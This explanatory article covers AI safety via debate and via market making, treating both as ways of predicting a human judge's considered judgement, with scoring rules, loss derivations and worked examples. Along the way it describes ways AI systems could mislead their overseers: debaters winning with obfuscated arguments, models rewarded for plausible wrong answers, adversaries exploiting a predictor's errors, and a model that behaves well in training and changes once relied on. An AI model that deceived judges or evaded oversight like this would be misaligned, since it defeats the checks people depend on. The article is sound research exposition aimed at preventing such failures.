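# Debate and market making as iterated prediction of human judgement in AI oversight

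## What does it mean to predict a person's considered judgement?

In AI safety, oversight means checking what an AI system produces and using the results to train it. This is harder when the system knows more than the people checking it. Some proposals address this by training a model to predict what a person would conclude about a question after hearing the relevant arguments, while a second model looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) does this explicitly. The earlier *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two models argue before a human judge. Debate involves much the same prediction, because a model wins only by anticipating the judge's verdict.

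### The oversight problem

The ordinary way to teach a model what people want is to ask them which of two outputs is better, then train the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works well when a person can recognise a good result but can't produce one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one.

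Asking a person directly for her judgement is unreliable when she cannot check the answer. A flaw may be too subtle for her to notice. A second model could point it out, but then she has to judge the criticism, which may also be flawed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists several reasons why direct questions get unreliable answers. People answer quickly, from habit and bias. They also lack specialist knowledge, and whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can depend on details of both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, need more computation than anyone can do in their head.

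A model that learns from such answers learns what looks right at first sight, even without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human data may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people rate highest, so a plausible wrong answer can earn the same reward as a correct one. They expect this problem to grow as systems get better at producing plausible answers whose errors nobody notices.

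### First reaction, considered judgement, truth

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Suppose a traveller has to pick between Alaska and Bali. She first picks Bali because it sounds warmer. Then someone points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and she switches to Alaska. Someone else mentions an expedited service that takes only two weeks, and she switches back. She may have felt quite sure at every stage, so Irving and colleagues continue the argument until the losing side no longer believes that another statement would change her mind, even if she thinks she can decide earlier.

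A model that advises this traveller could try to predict her first reaction, which is what quick ratings record. In this case it would give the answer she ended up with, but only by luck, because it would have recommended Bali even if no expedited service existed.

It could instead try to predict her considered judgement, the answer she would give after hearing the relevant arguments and counterarguments. That answer reflects the passport, the expedited service, and anything else that would have affected her answer if someone had raised it.

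Or it could aim at the truth about which holiday would turn out better. If the passport office has an unreported backlog, the traveller can weigh every argument on offer, choose Bali, and still miss her flight. A false argument that persuades better than a true one would also pull her judgement away from the truth.

The middle target is attractive for practical reasons. When people cannot check the answer to a question, there are no known true answers to train on, but we can observe what a person says after an hour of argument. And when a question is partly about taste, such as which holiday to take, there may be no right answer beyond what the traveller would settle on if she thought it through.

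### From Rawls to Christiano

The phrase "considered judgments" comes from the moral philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the judgements a person makes when she has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. She is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain from the result. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. A person looks for principles that fit her judgements, finds a case where the two clash, revises one or the other, and repeats this until her principles and judgements agree. In a narrow equilibrium she does little more than make her original opinions consistent. In a wide one, which Rawls doubted anyone could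 reach, she also considers every principle her judgements might plausibly fit, with the arguments for and against each.

For Rawls, considered judgements are the starting point of the process and are open to revision. AI proposals use the term for the result, which is closer to his wide equilibrium, and apply it to factual questions as well as moral ones. This use also faces a problem that worried Rawls, that no real person hears all the relevant arguments. So no one ever observes a considered judgement in the full sense, only what a particular person thought after a finite amount of argument.

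Paul Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* defines the idea in a form that a computer could in principle work with. Suppose you have a few days to answer a question Q, with all your usual tools and a function J that instantly answers any other question you put to it. R[J] denotes the answers you would give with J's help. If J already gives exactly these answers, so that J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, and Christiano says that J reflects your considered judgement. The traveller, for instance, could ask J whether the passport will come in time and how much she really minds the heat. Each reply would be the answer she would reach after spending a few days on that smaller question, again with J's help.

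A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such J exists, even though the definition seems circular, provided that J may give randomised answers. J's answers could still be bad, and Christiano raises two worries about this. The first is that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her knee-jerk reaction, and adults may be in the same position on harder subjects. He thinks there is a good chance that they are not, because adults know to ask how they should approach a question and can absorb the reply. The second is that the fixed point could be a harmful answer that makes anyone who reads it give the same answer to every question. He considers the extreme case unlikely.

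Definitions differ in how much they idealise the person. Irving and Askell imagine somebody who knows her own biases, has all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as she likes. They concede that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. Hubinger's more modest definition is what the judge would think after hearing every argument the adversary can present. The two definitions can lead to different answers to the holiday question, because Irving and Askell's ideal traveller knows about the backlog at the passport office, while Hubinger's knows about it only if the adversary can find it and tell her.

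### Why forecast a judgement instead of asking for it

Asking people for their considered judgements is expensive. A single one can take up to five hours of thinking and research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project description by Ought, a research organisation that worked on automating deliberation. First reactions take almost no time, and websites collect them in bulk as clicks and likes. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. A recommender tuned to popularity may offer her a lecture that seems useful at a glance but is full of errors. Five hours of fact-checking would expose them, but nobody is going to pay for millions of such checks.

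Predicting the person's judgement saves much of this time. Christiano proposed that a machine should consult the person on a random 1% of questions and predict what she would have said on the other 99%. If each consultation took five hours, the average question would take three minutes of her time. He had used the same idea in Arbital's *Approval-directed agents*, where an agent picks the action with the highest rating that its overseer would give "if he considered it at length". The agent only has to estimate that rating, so the overseer doesn't have to consider every action at length. Debate also needs to save the judge's time, and Irving and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the judge should decide most debates during training.

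The consultations also provide a check on the forecasts, because whenever the judge deliberates, her answer can be used to score the prediction. Irving and colleagues would test their model of the judge this way, by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. Christiano assumes a source of randomness that the predictor cannot anticipate, so the predictor cannot limit its good forecasts to the questions that will be checked.

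Scoring a predictor on a sample of questions only shows how well it does on similar questions. Christiano's first design failed because it drew its training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of which are meaningless. A predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question that anyone would ask. His revised design also trains the predictor to forecast which questions will come up in use, and draws the training questions from that forecast.

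Evans and colleagues tried to build a test of how well a model can forecast slow judgements. More than 800 people gave some 25,000 probability judgements, some on estimation problems (is a blue whale lighter than 50,000 kg?) and some on the accuracy of political statements. Each person answered within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise the answer twice, with a total of up to about four minutes for an estimate and eight for a political claim. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than expected. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the algorithms the researchers tried could make little use of the differences between questions. They concluded that their data made a poor test bed. The result is little evidence of what current language models could do with the same task, and a "slow" judgement of four minutes takes far less time than five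 hours of research.

### Scoring a forecast so that honesty pays

A forecast of the judge's answer is most useful as a probability, say 0.7 that the traveller will settle on Bali. Training a model to produce such probabilities requires a penalty that depends on both the forecast and the answer the judge then gives. The choice of penalty matters a lot.

Such a penalty is called a scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q can never lower its expected penalty by reporting some other distribution P. The rule is strictly proper if every report other than Q does worse. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the same condition for rewards, so their signs run the other way.)

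The logarithmic score is the standard example. If the forecaster reports probability p for Bali, the penalty is −log p when the traveller settles on Bali and −log(1 − p) when she settles on Alaska. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really assigns to Bali. Its expected penalty is then

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. For q strictly between 0 and 1, the second derivative, q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², is positive everywhere, so p = q is the only minimum and the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes.

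With natural logarithms and q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.611 for an honest report, 0.765 for exaggerating to 0.9, and 0.693 for hedging at 0.5. A seemingly reasonable alternative, the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Bali, 0 for Alaska), rewards exaggeration. The average penalty is then 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. A model trained on plain distance would learn to report 0 or 1 whenever its probability was even slightly above or below 0.5. Squaring the distance removes this incentive and gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from gaming their scores.

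A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster with a given belief, but the belief itself may be poor. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data one collects. The argument above also treats q as fixed, but q would change if the judge read the forecast and let it sway her.

### The parts of the scheme

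The judge (H) is the person whose judgement the scheme predicts, though experimenters often use a weaker model instead. The predictor (M) gives a probability for the judge's final answer. The adversary (Adv) searches for the argument that will move this prediction the most. In Hubinger's proposal, the adversary is discarded after training and the predictor becomes an oracle, a system that people use only to answer questions.

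Hubinger also wants both models to be myopic, meaning they should disregard later reward. A model with per-step myopia optimises only the current step, so an adversary of this kind produces its strongest argument at once. An adversary that counted later reward might instead release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. A model with per-episode myopia may plan ahead within the current conversation, as a debater has to, but it gives no weight to anything after the conversation ends. Hubinger warns that without this limit, a model might behave well during training in order to act differently once people rely on it.

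These parts work together in a loop of predicting, searching for a mismatch, and updating. A mismatch is a gap between the current prediction and either the prediction or the judge's own answer after a further argument. Suppose the predictor starts at 0.8 for Bali. The adversary brings up the passport, and the prediction drops to 0.1. It then brings up the expedited service, and the prediction rises to 0.75. If nothing else the adversary can say would change the prediction much, the prediction has settled. The judge then gives her answer, which determines how good each forecast was. Over many such rounds, the predictor should learn to allow for arguments before anyone makes them, and so to start near 0.75 in a case like this.

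## How does market making train its predictor and its adversary?

*AI safety via market making* describes the loop of predicting and arguing first in words, then as an algorithm for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is whether malpractice caused a patient's injury, and the judge has no training in medicine or law. The predictor has to forecast the probability she will assign to malpractice after reading everything the adversary can present to her.

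### One conversation, step by step

Let Q₀ be the question on its own. Starting with t = 1, each conversation runs as follows.

1. The predictor M reads the transcript so far, Qₜ₋₁, and gives a probability pₜ for the judge's final answer.
2. The adversary Adv reads the same transcript and writes an argument xₜ. It may query M while doing so.
3. The new argument goes at the end of the transcript, which becomes Qₜ.
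4. The next round starts from the longer transcript. The loop stops when M's predictions stop changing, or after a set number of rounds.
5. The judge H reads the question and all the arguments, then gives her own probability, h.

The judge answers once, at the end of the conversation, and her answer is the target for every prediction M made along the way. Ten rounds therefore give M ten training examples, though the judge reads only one transcript. The transcript includes the arguments but not M's predictions, so the predictions can't sway her unless the adversary quotes one.

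Nobody assigns the adversary a side. It can argue for malpractice in one round and against it in the next, depending on which would move the prediction further. If its first argument was misleading, exposing that argument may be its best move in the second round. (Hubinger also suggests letting it cross-examine a stored copy of itself for this purpose.)

In Hubinger's original version, the adversary could see only M's prediction for the current transcript. He later decided that the adversary must be able to query M on any input. With this access, the adversary can draft several arguments, check what M would predict after each, and submit the one with the largest effect. It can also cite M's answers to other questions as part of an argument, which matters when a question is too large for the judge to check.

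The stopping rule affects what M learns. If every conversation ends after five arguments, M learns to forecast what the judge thinks after five arguments, even if a sixth would have changed her mind. In the discussion below his post, Hubinger said that he meant the conversation to continue until the predictions stop changing, which assumes that they eventually do.

### The two losses

Running these steps doesn't train the models by itself. For a 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes ran the loop with open-weight language models but had not yet implemented the steps that update them. Training also requires a loss for each model, a number that the updates are meant to minimize. Text copies of Hubinger's post omit his formulas, so the losses given here are reconstructed from his description.

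M's loss in round t is

−h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ).

This is the cross-entropy between the judge's final probability h and the prediction pₜ. It has the same form as the expected logarithmic score, with h in place of the forecaster's belief q, so it is smallest when pₜ = h. If the judge answers yes or no, h is 1 or 0 and the formula reduces to the logarithmic score.

Adv's loss in round t is

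−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

The adversary minimizes this loss by moving M's prediction as far as possible in either direction. The adversary's reward is the same quantity without the minus sign.

Each update to M pushes every prediction it made in the conversation towards the judge's final answer, h, and pushes harder the further away the prediction was. This is because a neural network usually computes a probability from an unbounded number z, using p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the slope of M's loss with respect to z is then pₜ − h. The updates also apply to p₁, which M gave before reading any arguments, so M learns to account for arguments in advance.

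The judge can reach different final answers to the same question on different occasions, because the adversary may choose other arguments or the judge may weigh the same arguments differently. Since the loss is linear in h, M's best prediction is the average of the judge's possible final answers. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the judge will probably end up undecided, or that she will probably end up nearly certain of one answer but M cannot predict which.

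Each loss covers a single round because Hubinger wants both models to have per-step myopia, meaning that they consider only the current round. He adds oversight terms to both losses to help enforce this. Myopia keeps the adversary from spreading its information across rounds. It also removes the predictor M's incentive to steer the judge toward certainty. Even a perfect forecast has a loss above zero unless the judge is certain. With natural logarithms, the lowest loss M can reach is 0.664 if the judge ends at 0.62, but only 0.199 if she ends at 0.95. M's prediction influences which argument the adversary chooses next, so without myopia M could lower its later losses by giving predictions that draw out arguments which leave the judge nearly certain.

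### A worked example

Suppose M's initial prediction for malpractice is 0.30. The adversary points out that the surgeon drained an infected wound two days later than the guidelines recommend, and M's prediction rises to 0.70. The adversary then points out that the patient missed a follow-up appointment, and the prediction falls to 0.60. A third argument, about the hospital's staffing that week, changes the prediction little. The judge reads all three arguments and answers 0.62.

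| Round | M's prediction | M's loss | Loss above the minimum of 0.664 | Argument that follows | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.218 | Late drainage | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.015 | Missed appointment | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.001 | Staffing | See below |

The first loss, for example, is −0.62 log 0.30 − 0.38 log 0.70 = 0.88. Most of it is unavoidable because the judge ended up unsure. Only the excess over 0.664 reflects a bad forecast, and nearly all of this excess comes from round 1. M's opening prediction in the next similar case should be somewhat higher than 0.30.

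The adversary can gain without M losing, so the two models aren't playing a zero-sum game, even though their roles are opposed. For example, the argument about the missed appointment earned the adversary 0.10 and also brought M's prediction closer to the judge's final answer.

The judge's answer also corrects M when the adversary finds an argument that changes M's prediction but wouldn't change the judge's answer. Suppose an argument full of medical jargon raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.90, but the judge reads it and still answers 0.30. The adversary still receives a reward of 0.60, but M's loss is 1.64, compared with 0.61 if its prediction had stayed at 0.30. Training then makes M respond less to such arguments, which reduces the adversary's future reward for using them.

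### The reward for the last argument

The adversary's reward compares the predictions before and after an argument. No prediction follows the last argument, so the designer has to supply something else to compare with the prediction before it. Hubinger gives two options.

One option is to use the judge's answer. The staffing argument would then earn |0.62 − 0.60| = 0.02. This works with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a high reward. It requires only the size of the reward, not information about how a slightly different argument would have changed the judge's answer.

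The other option is to run M once more on the complete transcript. If M now predicts 0.61, the staffing argument earns 0.01. This suits a training method that differentiates through the reward, meaning that it calculates how small changes in the adversary's output would change the reward. A computer can do this calculation for M, whose equations it has, but not for a person. (Words are discrete, so in practice it would also need some approximation to carry the calculation through the text.)

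The two options give almost the same reward here because M predicts the judge well. The rewards differ more when M predicts poorly. Suppose the last argument would bring the judge down to 0.20, but M's prediction stays at 0.60. The adversary's reward is 0.40 if it is based on the judge's answer, and zero if it is based on M's extra prediction.

Whichever option the designer chooses, the adversary's reward for each earlier argument depends only on how M's prediction moves. If M underestimates how persuasive some kind of argument is, the adversary has little incentive to use it before the last round. M can learn how persuasive it is only if the adversary produces it anyway and the judge reads it. Using the judge's answer to reward the last argument gives the adversary at least one chance per conversation to benefit from M's underestimate.

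Using M's extra prediction, though, makes the adversary's reward independent of the judge, so the adversary can train on thousands of conversations that no person reads. But the longer it trains without the judge correcting M, the more it may specialise in exploiting M's mistakes.

### The market analogy

The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker is a dealer who continually quotes prices and trades at them. In a prediction market, people trade shares whose payout depends on whether some event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs p and pays $1 if the event happens, while a "no" share costs 1 − p and pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader has too little money to move the price by buying shares, but she can take an action that changes the event's probability to q.

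If q is higher than p, she should buy "yes" shares. One dollar buys 1/p of them, and each is worth q on average, so her expected profit per dollar is

q/p − 1 = (q − p)/p.

If q is lower than p, she should buy "no" shares, and her expected profit per dollar is

(1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 = (p − q)/(1 − p).

Her profit is proportional to the distance between q and p, so it is zero when they are equal. For example, at a price of 0.30, an action that raises the probability to 0.70 earns her $1.33 for each dollar she spends.

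Now suppose the price stays at p even though the trader is free to act. This suggests that none of her actions would move the probability far from p, since otherwise she could profit. Hubinger concludes that a stable price approximates the probability of the event after all possible manipulations, even if nobody has carried them out.

In Hubinger's scheme, M is the market maker and Adv is a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Such trading would be misconduct in an ordinary prediction market, but it is useful here because the event is the judge answering yes and Adv influences the judge through arguments. If the price for malpractice is stable at 0.62, that suggests Adv can find no argument that would move the judge far from 0.62.

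This inference depends on how good the adversary is at finding arguments and how well M predicts their effect. Hubinger points out that training runs for a limited number of rounds, whereas the analogy assumes that every possible manipulation has had its effect. He replies that if M's prediction has stopped changing, no single further argument would change it much, because the adversary would otherwise have used that argument. This does not rule out two arguments that have no effect separately but would change the judge's mind together.

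The adversary's reward also differs slightly from the trader's profit. The reward for a move of 0.10 is the same at any price and in either direction, but the trader earns more per dollar by raising a low price than by lowering it. Suppose the price is 0.20, one argument would raise it to 0.35, and another would lower it to 0. The trader would earn 0.75 per dollar by raising the price and 0.25 by lowering it. The adversary would get a reward of 0.15 for raising it and 0.20 for lowering it. So the two incentives can favour different arguments, although both disappear when no argument would move the price.

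*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses the term "market making" for a different arrangement, in which language models trade by presenting new evidence or reasoning and the price converges to their collective belief about the truth. In Hubinger's scheme, the price is a forecast of the judge's answer, so a price of 0.62 is evidence about the surgeon only to the extent that the judge's answer is. The 2025 paper also uses "myopic" for agents that are blind to past information, whereas Hubinger's myopic adversary reads the whole transcript and disregards only later reward.

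### Open-ended answers

A model that answers only yes or no has limited use, particularly if it can't explain itself and is sometimes wrong. Hubinger therefore also describes a version for arbitrary questions, in which M gives a probability distribution over everything the judge might write as her final answer. Language models can provide such a distribution because they give a probability for each next word given the words before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete answer.

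The rounds are the same as before. If the judge's final answer is a, M's loss in round t is −log M(a | Qₜ₋₁), where M(a | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability M gave that answer after reading the transcript so far. This is the usual loss for training a language model on text, applied here to the judge's answer, which M has to predict after each argument.

The adversary's loss needs a new measure of how far the prediction has moved. Hubinger describes it as measuring how well M's old prediction performs as a forecast of its new one. A formula that fits this description is

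Σₐ M(a | Qₜ) log M(a | Qₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The loss is low, and the reward high, when M now expects answers that it previously thought unlikely.

Suppose the question about the patient is now "What caused the injury?", and M assigns probabilities of 0.6 to late drainage, 0.3 to the missed appointment and 0.1 to an untreatable infection. The adversary produces a laboratory report on resistant bacteria, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Under the formula above, the adversary earns 1.79, whereas an irrelevant remark that left the probabilities unchanged would earn 0.90.

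If the adversary instead found strong evidence for the leading answer, so that the probabilities became 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, it would earn only 0.61, less than for the irrelevant remark. The yes-or-no version does not have this bias, since it rewards a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3. One way to fix the bias would be to subtract the entropy of the new distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The adversary would then earn nothing for the irrelevant remark, 0.23 for the evidence for late drainage and 0.90 for the laboratory report.

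Neither formula distinguishes a change of opinion from a change of wording. "The surgeon drained the wound too late" and "Late drainage" are different strings, and M gives each its own probability. An argument that merely led the judge to answer in French would greatly change the distribution. A practical version would need to group answers that mean the same thing.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to decisions of any kind. After each argument, the evaluator notes what she would do if she had to act then. After seeing all the arguments, she estimates how much each change of plan improved the outcome. The model that supplied the argument receives this estimate, minus any price charged for the argument, as its reward.

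Their mechanism connects neatly with Hubinger's losses if the decision is to state a probability and the payoff is the logarithmic score. Suppose an argument moves the evaluator from p to r, and she ends at h after reading everything. Leaving out any price, its reward is

h log(r/p) + (1 − h) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

This equals the loss for p minus the loss for r, using the earlier formula for M's loss. The reward for an argument is the amount by which it improved the forecast, as measured by the final answer. With the probabilities from the malpractice example, the reward would be 0.20 for the argument about late drainage and 0.01 for the one about the missed appointment.

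Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for any change in the probability, whether or not it lasts. Suppose the first argument had exaggerated the delay and pushed the probability from 0.30 to 0.95, before later arguments brought the judge to 0.62. Hubinger's formula would give this argument a reward of 0.65. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would give it −0.29, because 0.95 was a worse forecast of her final view than 0.30 had been. Their scheme uses the evaluator's own changing opinion instead of M's forecasts, so there is no separate predictor to keep at the end.

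### Why the adversary is discarded

Hubinger keeps only the predictor because the adversary's objective is highly unstable. Every argument that moves M's predictions earns the adversary less reward as M learns from it. Once M has learnt how much late drainage matters to judges, its opening prediction reflects this, and the adversary gets almost no reward for pointing it out. The adversary then has to find something M hasn't yet taken into account.

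If training worked perfectly, no argument would earn the adversary any reward, so it would have nothing left to learn from. Its final output might be anything that M had already learnt to discount. Even before that stage, training selects the adversary's arguments for their effect on M's predictions, which doesn't ensure a balanced account of the case.

After training, M can be used without the adversary. A user gives M the question Q₀ and reads its first prediction, p₁, with no arguments and no judge. This takes a single run of the model instead of a whole conversation, but in the yes-or-no version the user gets only a number such as 0.62, with no mention of the drainage or the missed appointment. The open-ended version can be more informative, because M can write the kind of answer the judge would have given. That answer can include reasons if the judges explained their answers during training.

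## How is debate a prediction of human judgement?

In a debate, two models each give an answer and argue for it, and the judge picks the winner. To win regularly, a debater has to choose answers and arguments that the judge will still prefer after the opponent has replied, which requires predicting the judge's decision well. Debaters never state this prediction, whereas the predictor in market making explicitly forecasts the judge's answer.

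### The game

Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. A debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

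The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." As in market making, nobody assigns sides, so neither debater has to defend a lie. A debater may answer that the question is too hard to settle in the turns available, but it has to defend that claim, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate.

A debate follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, Alice first proposed Alaska and Bob proposed Bali. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. All the points and counterpoints form a tree too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues argue that one path through this tree is evidence about the rest if two strong opponents chose it. They compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end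 and learn which player is probably better.

After training, a user can stop at step 2 and simply read a debater's answer.

### Where prediction comes in

Suppose the judge would choose Bali with probability 0.8 after hearing only the two answers, 0.1 after hearing about the passport, and 0.75 after also hearing about the expedited service. A debater that forecasts only her first reaction will open with Bali. One that looks a reply ahead will open with Alaska, because it expects the passport to turn her against Bali. One that looks two replies ahead will open with Bali, because it expects the expedited service to change her mind again. Without the expedited service, Alaska would be the better opening, so a debater must anticipate the whole exchange to know which answer to give.

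In general, let V(s) be the probability that Alice wins from transcript s when both sides play as well as they can. At the end of the debate, V(s) is the probability that the judge picks Alice. Before that,

V(s) = max V(s, x) if Alice speaks next, and V(s) = min V(s, x) if Bob does,

where x ranges over the statements available to the speaker. A debater doesn't need to calculate V, but its choices have to be roughly those that V would recommend. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a value network, a second model that estimates the final result from an unfinished game. In debate, a value network would read a partial transcript and forecast the verdict, which is almost what Hubinger's predictor M does.

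This reading comes partly from the proposals themselves. A debater that gives up because it expects nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind is predicting her judgement. The learned model of the judge that decides most training debates is also a predictor, and Irving and colleagues expect it to need less data than the debaters because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is more explicit about prediction. In its formal model, both the debaters and the judge can consult human judgement. The judge does this by asking a person, while a debater predicts what a person would answer, using knowledge from pretraining and earlier debates. Hubinger expects market making and debate to settle on very similar answers.

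However, treating a debater's opening answer as a forecast of considered judgement is an interpretation, as is equating a value network with M. Irving and colleagues describe the debaters as competing to convince the judge, and they hope that honesty is the winning strategy. This depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate can be read as prediction without this claim, because successful debaters would still be good at predicting verdicts if lies were easy to defend, though the verdicts would be less reliable.

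Debate is also an imperfect prediction of the judge's opinion in two ways. First, a debate produces no probability. If the judge would choose Bali 75% of the time, a debater does best by answering Bali every time, and a user who reads that answer can't tell whether the chance was 75% or 99%. Second, a verdict on the debaters may differ from an opinion on the question. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, and Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should punish misleading statements even if the result doesn't answer the original question. Suppose Alice correctly recommends Alaska but invents a statistic about its weather, and Bob exposes it. The judge may award Bob the win while still planning to go to Alaska.

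### Zooming in on one disputed claim

When a question is too large for the judge to check even with every argument in front of her, the debaters can break the answer into sub-claims and argue about only one of them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 19. She gives the correct 11 for the numbers below 32, so she has to claim 8 for the rest, where there are only 7. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After six divisions, she might be left with the claim that 49 is prime. The judge knows that 49 is 7 × 7, so Bob wins, and the judge has only had to do some addition and check one number.

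There are more than 10³⁰ candidates with up to 100 binary digits, but halving the set 100 times is enough to leave only one. If Alice's original count is correct, Bob can't win, because he can't point to a half with a wrong count.

The same idea leads to a general result for debates in which the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The range of problems that the debaters and this judge can solve together grows with the number of statements.

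| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge accepts the question as it stands | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice has an opening that wins whatever Bob does, with both continuing to alternate | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than P and NP, although nobody has proved this. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because a standard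 theorem shows that every such problem can take the form "there is a first statement such that, for every second statement, there is a third…", ending in a check that takes polynomial time. Alice supplies the statements that must exist, and Bob chooses replies to test them.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The first assumption turned out to matter a great deal. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and with limited computing power he may be unable to find out.

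### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about a large number.

Let x be the product of two large primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both run the test, so they know that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob challenges a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges, and Bob has to guess again. He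 wins only if he guesses correctly every time. If exactly one sub-claim is false at each level, his chance of winning after d rounds is 1 in 10ᵈ.

The judge has a similar problem. She sees a plausible argument in which Bob has failed to find a mistake. If she accepts such arguments, a debater that predicts her well will learn to win by obfuscating. If she instead distrusts every long argument in which Bob can't find a mistake, Alice loses even when she is right. Barnes was concerned about this partly because obfuscated arguments had appeared without prompting in earlier experiments.

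For this number, the debaters could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test itself. The problem is harder to avoid when Bob's doubts about the conclusion rest on something he can't easily explain, such as long experience with similar cases.

### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

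Alice must now show her work when she claims that a huge range contains no factor, and a check of every number in it would be too long to write out. Bob can check any argument short enough to write down by predicting what a person would say about each step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and he will find it. The method gets its name from being efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

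People don't always agree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which human answers are partly random and the debaters' predictions are explicit. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. When Alice leaves out a study, she has to state the probability that a human rater would see a clear flaw in it, say 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

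This version also addresses a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. When an argument has many uncertain steps, a dishonest debater could pick a plausible outcome at each one and still reach a very unlikely conclusion. In the new protocol, independent copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and compare the result with Alice's stated probability to decide the outcome. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither debater can choose the outcome alone.

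The number of ratings needed to settle a dispute is fixed but can be large. It depends on K, which measures how much the probability of the final answer can change when the probabilities of individual human answers change slightly. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require Alice's probability to be correct to within 1/600 and call for about 20 million ratings. These constants make the proof work and are not recommendations for practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also checked a version of the proof by computer, with different constants. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, so the method saves little when small disagreements between people can add up over a long argument.

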